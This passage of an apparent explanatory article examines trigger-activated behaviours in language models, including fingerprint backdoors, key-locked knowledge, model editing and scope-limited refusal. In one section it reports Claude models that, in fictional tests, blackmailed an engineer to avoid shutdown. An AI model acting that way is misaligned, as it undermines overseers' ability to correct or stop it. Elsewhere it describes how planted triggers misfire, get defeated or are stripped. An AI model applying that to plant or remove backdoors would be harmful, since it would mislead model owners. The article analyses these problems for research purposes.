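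|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| 2 | The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 | An ordinary request inside the real dialogue | 112 | 50.9% |
| 4 | An ordinary request, with a note that mentions a fingerprint | 112 | 47.3% |
| 5 | A new random string inside the real dialogue | 8 | 100% |
| 6 | A new random string, with the same note | 8 | 100% |

The inputs in the table follow Li and Kim's published examples, which put the exact dialogue at levels 3 and 5. Their separate descriptions of the levels put it at levels 4 and 6, which would make each level closer to the keys than the one before. If the examples are right, level 4 resembles the keys less than level 3 does, so its slightly lower rate is expected.

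The model responded to all eight strings at level 5, though with so few tests the true rate could be as low as about 69%. The strings were new to the model, so a detector that recognised the secret strings should have ignored all of them. This model seems to have learned to respond to almost any gibberish in the right surroundings.

The training set had included eight near misses, but they were evidently not enough. Li and Kim also examined nine attention heads in the model's last three layers. With both real and false keys, the heads focused on the first token of the dialogue after the random string. This is consistent with the model relying on the dialogue, but strong attention to a token does not prove that the token caused the answer.

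The false activations harm an ownership claim less than one might expect from the figures, because an unrelated model would still be very unlikely to answer with the word for hedgehog. But they weaken the claim that the keys are secret, since someone who guesses the form of the dialogue doesn't need the strings. And if one dialogue produces the answer whatever string it contains, eight successful keys provide little more evidence than one.

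With no input, the model produced the word in 14 of 2,000 texts (0.7%), whereas *Instructional Fingerprinting* reported one in 2,000 for the same model. When Li and Kim trained for eight passes through the data instead of three, the number of texts containing the word rose only from 14 to 18, which could be chance, but the word's total appearances rose from 17 to 59. A publisher who keeps training to make the fixed answer more certain may therefore also make it easier to discover.

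Li and Kim also found that people who deliberately set out to defeat SafeTrigger or SudoLM often succeeded.

### Reliability

Li and Kim use this heading for risks that arise from how people use a scheme. They added a second fingerprint to a marked model and found that both then worked, which lets a thief make a rival claim, as with Chain & Hash. *Instructional Fingerprinting* had presented this as an advantage. The paper described putting three fingerprints into one model and compared the result to the MIT License, a software licence that lets people build on a program as long as they keep the original notice. It suggested settling rival claims through a trusted third party that would keep a record of the keys. Li and Kim point out that such a register could leak. Once a publisher has revealed a key publicly, anyone with a copy of the model can also train that key out.

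SudoLM had a different problem. When Li and Kim supplied the correct key and asked about the restricted authors, the model got only 42.5% of the answers right and often invented details. A model that had only learned the biographies got 87.5% right. Liu and colleagues had measured how much of the reference answer's wording a reply contains, and found almost no difference between the model with the lock (0.933) and without it (0.947). A wrong name in an otherwise faithful sentence barely lowers that score. This could explain some of the disagreement between the two tests, but probably not all of it, because the gap Li and Kim found is so large.

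### How broad the behaviour is, and how much the model must judge

Li and Kim explain these results by two features of the schemes, behaviour density and decision complexity. Behaviour density is how much of the model's possible output the trigger can bring out. The fingerprint is sparse because it leads to one word, while refusals and medical answers are "clustered" because they cover a wide range of texts. Decision complexity is how much the model has to determine before it responds. The fingerprint only requires recalling a memorised pair. By their count, SafeTrigger requires one decision, whether the prefix is present, and SudoLM requires two, whether the subject is restricted and whether the key is present.

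They expect a broad behaviour to overlap with the model's ordinary output. Installing it is then more likely to disturb other answers, and later training on other answers is more likely to disturb the behaviour. Each judgement also adds a boundary at which the model can go wrong. Li and Kim's conference slides accordingly rate the fingerprint as structurally the most secure of the three and SudoLM as the riskiest. (A table in their appendix exchanges the labels of SafeTrigger and SudoLM, which contradicts the rest of the paper and the slides.)

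The account fits the two extremes, since the fingerprint was easy to install, harmless and durable, and SudoLM was none of these. But it doesn't explain why two versions of SudoLM in the same category differed in accuracy. The version restricting medical questions scored 93.0%, and the one restricting 20 authors scored 67.4%. The model already recognises medicine as a subject, but it has to remember each author because only the list connects them. How natural the boundary is seems to matter as much as how many boundaries there are.

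SafeTrigger is also harder to classify than Li and Kim suggest. The company adds the prefix to every conversation, so the model must both recognise the prefix and tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The scheme may work well because the chat model could already tell these requests apart before the customer's training. Its persistence is weak evidence either way, because Li and Kim renewed the safety examples.

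The three schemes differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effects of breadth and judgement. SudoLM used far more training data than the fingerprint and a different training method, either of which could explain some of the drop in its benchmark scores. *Backdoor4Good* installed broad behaviours with only 400 examples each, and the triggers nearly always activated them, so breadth alone doesn't make a trigger hard to install. A better test would keep the model, training method and number of examples the same and change only the breadth of the answers.

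Li and Kim's two measures also leave out how wide a range of inputs the model has learned to treat as the trigger. Density measures the range of outputs, and the fingerprint has only one, but a wide range of inputs falsely activated it. Li and Kim do list accidental activation as a typical weakness of sparse schemes.

### The dispute over the name

Li and Kim want researchers to stop using the term "positive backdoor" because they think readers easily take it as a promise of safety. They propose "Secret Alignment" as a neutral name for any hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour. They also want researchers to treat every protective claim based on such a link as "not secure by default" until tests of all six properties support it. If a scheme fails, the tests should show which kind of security failed. For example, SudoLM fails on confidentiality when it answers without the key, and on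 availability when it refuses legitimate questions.

Li and Kim answer three objections. Some critics hold that backdoors are malicious by nature, and that using them for defence makes attacks respectable. Li and Kim reply that a neutral name makes it easier to define threats and set standards. That explains their choice of words more than it answers the worry, because publishing a better way to install triggers helps attackers whatever it is called.

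Other critics say that cryptography and ordinary system controls should do this work. Li and Kim agree that these can give stronger guarantees, but expect people to use triggers anyway because they take few resources and are easy to add. The objection is strongest against SudoLM. Its threat model assumes that users can only send queries, so the operator controls the service and could check the key with ordinary software. A model is needed only to judge what a question is about. Liu and colleagues rejected an external filter, arguing that an ordinary model may mix restricted and unrestricted knowledge in one reply and the filter would then block too much. In the re-test, the better version of SudoLM itself blocked 9% of legitimate queries.

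The last objection is that success on a benchmark is enough, since machine-learning researchers can rarely prove a claim or test it exhaustively. Li and Kim answer that claims of protection are unusually sensitive to narrow testing, and their results support this. The fingerprint passed its activation test perfectly but failed on new strings, and the medical lock refused nearly every unauthorised question until the model was trained on Alpaca.

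In *Backdoor4Good*, which appeared two months earlier, in March 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues take the other side. They argue that backdoors "need not be inherently malicious", and that intent and governance decide whether one is a threat or a safety feature. They treat BackdoorAlign and SudoLM as special cases of their own framework. They also describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent and meaningful, so "secret" would be the wrong word for them. That description fits a visible "safety mode" switch, but not a fingerprint or a password. Nor does it fit their own triggers, which the owner controls and users can't see.

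The two groups disagree more about how to describe the method than about the evidence. Li, Zhao and colleagues concede that persistence is "adaptive rather than absolute" and that several triggers in one model can suppress one another. They also call for tools to check which triggers a model contains and whether these match its declared policies. But they list tamper resistance as a strength of their method, while Li and Kim would not describe it that way until it had passed tests against deliberate interference.

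Li and Kim rightly object to "positive", because it describes the developer's purpose and readers may take it as a description of how well the trigger works. "Secret Alignment" also sounds like praise, since researchers normally use "alignment" to mean making a model behave as people intend. That makes it an odd name for a backdoor that an attacker has planted. "Trigger-activated behaviour", Li and Kim's plain description of the mechanism, avoids both problems.

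## Why fixed answers do not extend to inputs nobody listed

The fingerprinted model that Li and Kim retested gave the fixed answer to all eight of its keys, but also to eight random strings that were not in its training data. The training examples evidently fit a looser rule than the developers intended. Developers can never fully rule out such a rule, because they can check only a tiny part of what people might type.

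### The argument from a finite list

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training and testing cover a finite list of inputs.
2. Many different models would give the right answer to every input on the list.
3. Some of those models would give different answers to inputs that are not on it.
4. Success on the list therefore can't settle how a particular model will answer other inputs.

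A developer cannot write a list long enough to cover every query a model might receive. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ queries of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

Different weights can fit the same list of fixed answers and still give different answers to unlisted queries. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and answers a query of two numbers, (p, q), with ap + bq. The only training example is the query (1, 1) with the answer 4. Weights of 4 and 0 fit it, and so do 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. For the unlisted query (1, 0), these three models answer 4, 2 and 0. In a language model with eight billion weights and sixty training examples, far more combinations of weights can fit the examples and still differ on other queries.

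Training examples also don't determine which other inputs will act as triggers. Suppose a developer trains a model to treat "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER" as a key query and a question about boiling an egg as an ordinary one. At least three rules for separating key queries from ordinary ones fit both examples.

| Rule | "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER" | "How long should I boil an egg?" | "Does every row need a UNIQUE IDENTIFIER?" | "PRODUCT KEY" |
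|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole query is this phrase | Fixed answer | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| The query contains this phrase | Fixed answer | Normal | Fixed answer | Normal |
| The whole query is two words in capitals | Fixed answer | Normal | Normal | Fixed answer |

Training on "PRODUCT KEY" with a normal answer would eliminate the last rule. The other two would still give different answers to the longer sentence, and after the developer adds that sentence too, other rules will give different answers to another input.

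Training a model to give a fixed answer to a key query is meant to leave its answers to all other inputs unchanged, while training it to refuse listed harmful requests is meant to make it refuse unlisted ones too. Success on the listed queries guarantees neither result, but we can't infer from this that the model will go wrong on unlisted inputs, or how often.

### Models that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere

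Experiments support the third premise. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained models for images, medical records and language several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness.

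Training data that favor the wrong rule cause a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink around spots doctors had already judged cancerous. Any model trained on those pictures would tend to learn the same shortcut. When training is underspecified, two runs of the same recipe can have different faults, so a publisher who repeats the training also has to repeat the tests.

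*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers used two small sizes of Pythia, a family of public models, each with ten versions that differ only in the random seed of their pre-training. They fine-tuned every version on the same facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of these facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among versions with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% among those with 410 million. Training a weak version to imitate the internal activations of a strong one raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%. Part of the difference therefore came from what pre-training had left inside the model, which was not visible in the fine-tuning examples.

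Such differences may shrink as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. Only the larger models became more alike again late in training. Fixed answers are often rare words, on which the models agreed less reliably than on common ones.

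### What 200 successful tests can show

The limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had reported series of operations with no complications. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule slightly overestimates the exact limit, giving 1.5% instead of 1.49% for 200 tests and 30% instead of 26% for ten. Because the error is larger for small samples, Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to series of more than 30.

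The calculation assumes that the tests are an independent random sample of the inputs the model will later receive. Sending one key query 200 times measures only how often random drawing spoils the answer to that query. Suppose instead that the tests represent a share c of later traffic, and that the rest consists of kinds of query that nobody tried. The model could fail on every one of those, so the upper limit becomes:

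f_max ≈ c × 3/n + (1 − c)

If c is 90% and all 200 tests succeed, the limit is 1.35% plus 10%, or 11.35%. Running 20,000 tests of the same kind would reduce the 1.35% to almost nothing but leave the 10% unchanged. A developer who has a few hundred successes will usually learn more from testing a new kind of input than from testing more of the old kind.

The test queries also have to be new. If a model fails five of 200 queries and the developer trains it on those five, a perfect score on the same 200 no longer estimates how often the model fails on other queries. The developer needs another set to find out whether the training also corrected the model's answers to similar queries.

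A model may do worse on later inputs than on its tests even when only the wording differs. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had one model reword about 600 school science questions and another answer both versions with greedy decoding. Both models tested this way, which had seven billion weights each, were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the reworded questions. For example, Mistral's score on the easier questions fell from 84% to 74%. Some rewordings changed the meaning, which explains part of the drop. The models may also have seen the original questions during pre-training, in which case their scores on those questions overstated how well they answer unfamiliar ones.

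### An answer with a radius

A developer can make a fixed answer cover more wordings by widening its trigger, but a wider trigger also catches more queries that should get normal answers. Ordinary training offers no direct control over this width. GRACE, a method for correcting a model after release, turns it into a number that the developer can set. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, leave the model's weights unchanged and attach a table to one of its layers. Each entry contains a key k, a replacement value v and a radius ε. When a query arrives, the program does the following:

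1. Take the activations that enter the chosen layer at the last token of the query. This list of numbers is the query's position.
2. Find the nearest key in the table and measure its distance, d.
3. If d is less than that key's radius, replace the layer's output with v. Earlier training has adjusted v so that the remaining layers produce the wanted answer.
4. Otherwise, let the layer work as usual.

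Suppose a paraphrase of the stored query lies at a distance of 2 and an unrelated query at a distance of 3. A radius of 2.5 gives the right result for both. If the paraphrase lies at 4 instead, no radius gives the right result for both. A radius below 3 misses the paraphrase, one above 4 includes the unrelated query, and one between 3 and 4 does both. The method therefore depends on the layer placing queries with the same meaning close together.

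Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the trade-off on T5, a small question-answering model with 60 million weights. After making 3,000 corrections, they tested the model on held-out rewordings of the corrected questions. A starting radius of 3.0 generally gave more correct answers to these rewordings than a radius of 0.1, but the smaller radius best preserved the model's performance on its original test. Corrections also carried over to new wordings better when made in the model's middle layers than in layers near its end.

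GRACE also adjusts the radii as corrections arrive. Suppose the starting radius is 3 and a new correction lies 4 away from an existing key. If the two have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius to 6. If their answers differ, it gives each a radius of 2, so that they meet halfway. The enlarged radius covers every position within 6 of the key, although only one new example supported the change. Any unrelated query that falls within it now gets the stored answer, and the developer won't know until someone sends such a query.

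Sharing entries keeps the table small when many queries have the same answer. GRACE stored 1,000 corrections to T5 in 137 entries. It needed 1,341 entries for 1,392 corrections in another task, where nearly every correction was a different sentence. A set of key queries with separate answers would likewise need nearly one entry per query.

Some failures can't be fixed by making a stored answer apply to more inputs. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. That correction doesn't change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic, though it should. Extending the stored answer to that question would make the model answer "COVID", which is also wrong, because the two questions need different answers.

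### Edited answers in realistic use

Researchers who edit facts into models have usually reported success rates near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these rates hold in ordinary question answering. They edited the correct answers into three models for questions the models had got wrong, one question at a time. Averaged over six methods, the edits succeeded 95.6% of the time in the usual test and 38.9% in a realistic one.

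To find the reasons, Yang and colleagues changed the test conditions for 3,000 questions on Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a restricted form of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT change selected weights directly, and GRACE and WISE add a separate memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
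| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The input changes only in the second row. GRACE loses 58.6 points there, probably because the instruction moves the query's position outside the stored radius. ROME loses only 5.5 points there, of a total drop of about 43, so most of its drop comes from grading the same inputs more strictly. Its original success rate was therefore inflated even for listed queries.

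The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the usual test gives the model the correct earlier tokens before asking for the next one. This keeps a mistake at the start of an answer from spoiling the rest, but in real use the model has to continue from whatever it has written. The last row removes the usual test's practice of cutting off the answer at the length of the correct one, which hides anything that follows. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, which a developer who needs exact wording would count as a failure.

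Rewording the query also lowered success, even under the lenient grading. In CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing edits, the average success rate fell from 96.5% for the original wording to 40.5% for a reworded version. In two other sets, it fell from about 96% to between 78% and 79%.

Adding each failed query to the list as users find it does not work well with these methods, because the repairs interfere with one another. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success in the realistic test was about 9%. FT-M did best, at about 40%, but it also badly damaged the model's answers to unrelated questions.

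### When the question says "not"

A model can also give the edited answer when the query is negated, which makes that answer wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", then tested them on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edited answer after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the method behind one version of MCEdit.

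| Dataset | Original query | Query with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four datasets. The dataset in the last row is an exception, since "not" nearly always suppressed the edited answer there. On the other three, the model mostly gave the edited answer despite the "not". Some of this failure may predate the edit. If the unedited model would also have written "French" after "is not", the edit changed the answer without making the model worse at negation.

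The reverse test gave a similar result. After an edit stating that Darrieux's mother language is *not* English, the model still tended to complete the positive sentence with "English". With AlphaEdit, the model made this error 83% of the time on Multi-CounterFact.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also asked edited models to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true. The correct answer was always "true". When they used AlphaEdit to edit Qwen2.5-7B on Multi-CounterFact, the model completed the sentence with the new fact for 86.0% of the edits, but judged only 31.2% of the new statements correctly. It therefore usually rejected a statement that it would have produced when completing the sentence.

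They explain these results by the edit's objective. The edit changes the model's activations at the last token of the subject, "Darrieux", until "English" becomes probable. The objective doesn't cover queries about Darrieux that should have another answer, so a direct link between the name and the word is enough to satisfy it. Adding near misses would cover those queries, as it does for triggers. Such a link may be harmless in a fingerprint, because the key doesn't need to mean anything. It is a serious fault in a correction, which people expect the model to apply when they ask about the same fact in another way.

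### Refusing everything outside a task

Some operators want a model to give one fixed answer to an open-ended category of queries. For example, a shopping assistant should decline to write computer code or poetry. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained models to perform certain tasks and to answer all other requests with "I cannot answer that." Nobody can list all other requests, so they trained the models on some kinds of forbidden task and tested them on others.

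In one experiment, Mistral-7B was trained to accept six kinds of text task, such as summarising and judging sentiment, and to refuse mathematics problems and program execution. A second experiment swapped the two groups. General questions and everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe, were kept out of training to test the model on unseen tasks. The table shows the results of the first experiment, then the second.

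| Method | Trained kinds refused | Unseen kinds refused | Permitted tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% | 10% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% | 1% / 0% |
| Preference optimisation | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% | 1% / 1% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% | 10% / 16% |
| Probe | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% | 19% / 4% |

The fine-tuned model performed almost perfectly on the kinds of task in its training data, but refused only 28% and 52% of the unseen ones. In the first experiment it did worse on unseen tasks than the system prompt alone, even though it had the same prompt. The model may have learned to refuse mathematics and programs rather than to follow the broader instruction. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only two unseen kinds of task, but the gap between 95% and 28% is too large to dismiss.

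The methods that refused more unseen tasks also tended to refuse more permitted ones, much as a larger radius in GRACE covers more unrelated queries. Circuit Breakers changes the direction of the model's activations on forbidden queries. This disrupts the model's output but does not teach it the set sentence, so an operator who wants that exact sentence needs another program to supply it. The probe is a small separate classifier that uses the model's activations to determine whether the model may answer. It did well on unseen tasks, but in the first experiment it blocked nearly one in five permitted queries.

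When Yunis and colleagues fine-tuned models to allow only sentiment analysis, adding more kinds of forbidden task to the training data made the models refuse many more unseen kinds. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128. A new kind of example can eliminate rules that would still fit the data after many examples of one kind.

### Teaching the reasons

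Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe the same problem with a much broader behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could misbehave to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. They tried to prevent this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

The first training set contained about 10,000 invented scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and in every one the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these examples lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests only to 15%. When the assistant's replies also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. However, training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits,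 which cover a wider range of situations.

In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma. They ask for advice about a situation where breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude gives a careful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Training on just three million tokens of this data matched the result of the 85-million-token dataset on the original tests. The resulting model also did better in the audits, although the assistant never faced such a dilemma in the training conversations.

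Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios like the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

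Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing examples of it. Their results support this on the original tests, where adding ethical reasoning to similar scenarios cut the rate from 15% to 3%. The audits are harder to interpret. The 85-million-token dataset also contained ethical reasoning but brought no such benefit on the audits, so ethical reasoning wasn't enough when every scenario resembled the tests. The advice data changed both the situation and the quality of the replies. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing that data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow the constitution more closely, the rate on the original tests rose to 19%.

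They also acknowledge that Opus 4.5's score of zero on their tests for this kind of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee safety in all situations. Giving reasons also can't help with every trained answer. A model can apply the purpose of a refusal to a new request, but there is no reason why the answer to a random string should be "hedgehog".

### Memorised pairs that do generalise

The finite-list argument does not rule out good generalisation, and there is good evidence that memorised pairs can be a starting point for it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented facts in which a meaningless token stood for the relation between two names. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", for example, [X] meant that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother. The model saw 100 facts for each of five relations, twenty times over. At this stage, nothing in the training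 data explained what [X] meant.

Wu and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned the model on half of the facts, using an ordinary question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The model had seen the other half only with the meaningless token. Even so, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights correctly answered 76% of questions about that half. It could also answer when the questions were reworded or asked in German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. The approach worked in eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

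More memorisation improved later generalisation, contrary to the common view that rote learning prevents it. The table shows results for 100 facts about authors. In each case, the second stage used 50 facts, one wording of the question and a single pass through the data.

| Passes in the memorising stage | Accuracy, trained wording | Accuracy, new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 94% | 89% |
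| 10 | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

After twenty passes of memorising, seeing just one fact eight times in the second stage was enough for the model to answer 76% of questions in new wordings. In its activations, the model had already grouped the facts by relation, and the second stage brought its representation of the meaningless token closer to that of the ordinary question. This may be why one example could change how the model used all 100 facts.

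These results show that a memorised pair need not stay tied to its original wording. The fingerprint in *CTCC*, which responded to all 47 new contradictions, is further evidence of this. In both cases, the examples shared a relation that the model could recognise and apply again. The examples in a typical fingerprint share no such relation. If ten random strings have ten unrelated answers, no rule determines the answer to an eleventh.

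The second stage also supplied information that the memorised list lacked. Before that stage, the model answered only 36% of ordinary questions correctly. A developer who wants an answer to carry over to other inputs therefore has to teach the model what the pairs mean. Wu and colleagues warn that a small amount of malicious training could give harmless memorised facts a harmful interpretation. How the model applies the pairs to other inputs then depends on training that may come after the developer's last test.

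Even when a model has generalised, it may still not give an answer in the exact wording required. Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 tokens of greedy output. Across the five relations, the average probability of the right name was only 17% with new wordings, compared with 79% for the held-back facts in the trained wording. Greedy decoding can still produce a name with a low probability, but a service that samples at random would often give something else.

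The experiments also only partly show how widely the new behaviour applies. For each relation, Wu and colleagues tested ten new wordings that should produce the answer and three unrelated prompts that should not. The model didn't give the answer to the unrelated prompts, but a question about Gene Finley's aunt would be a harder test. If the model replied "Cody Ross" to that too, it would have learned to connect two names without learning which relation connects them.
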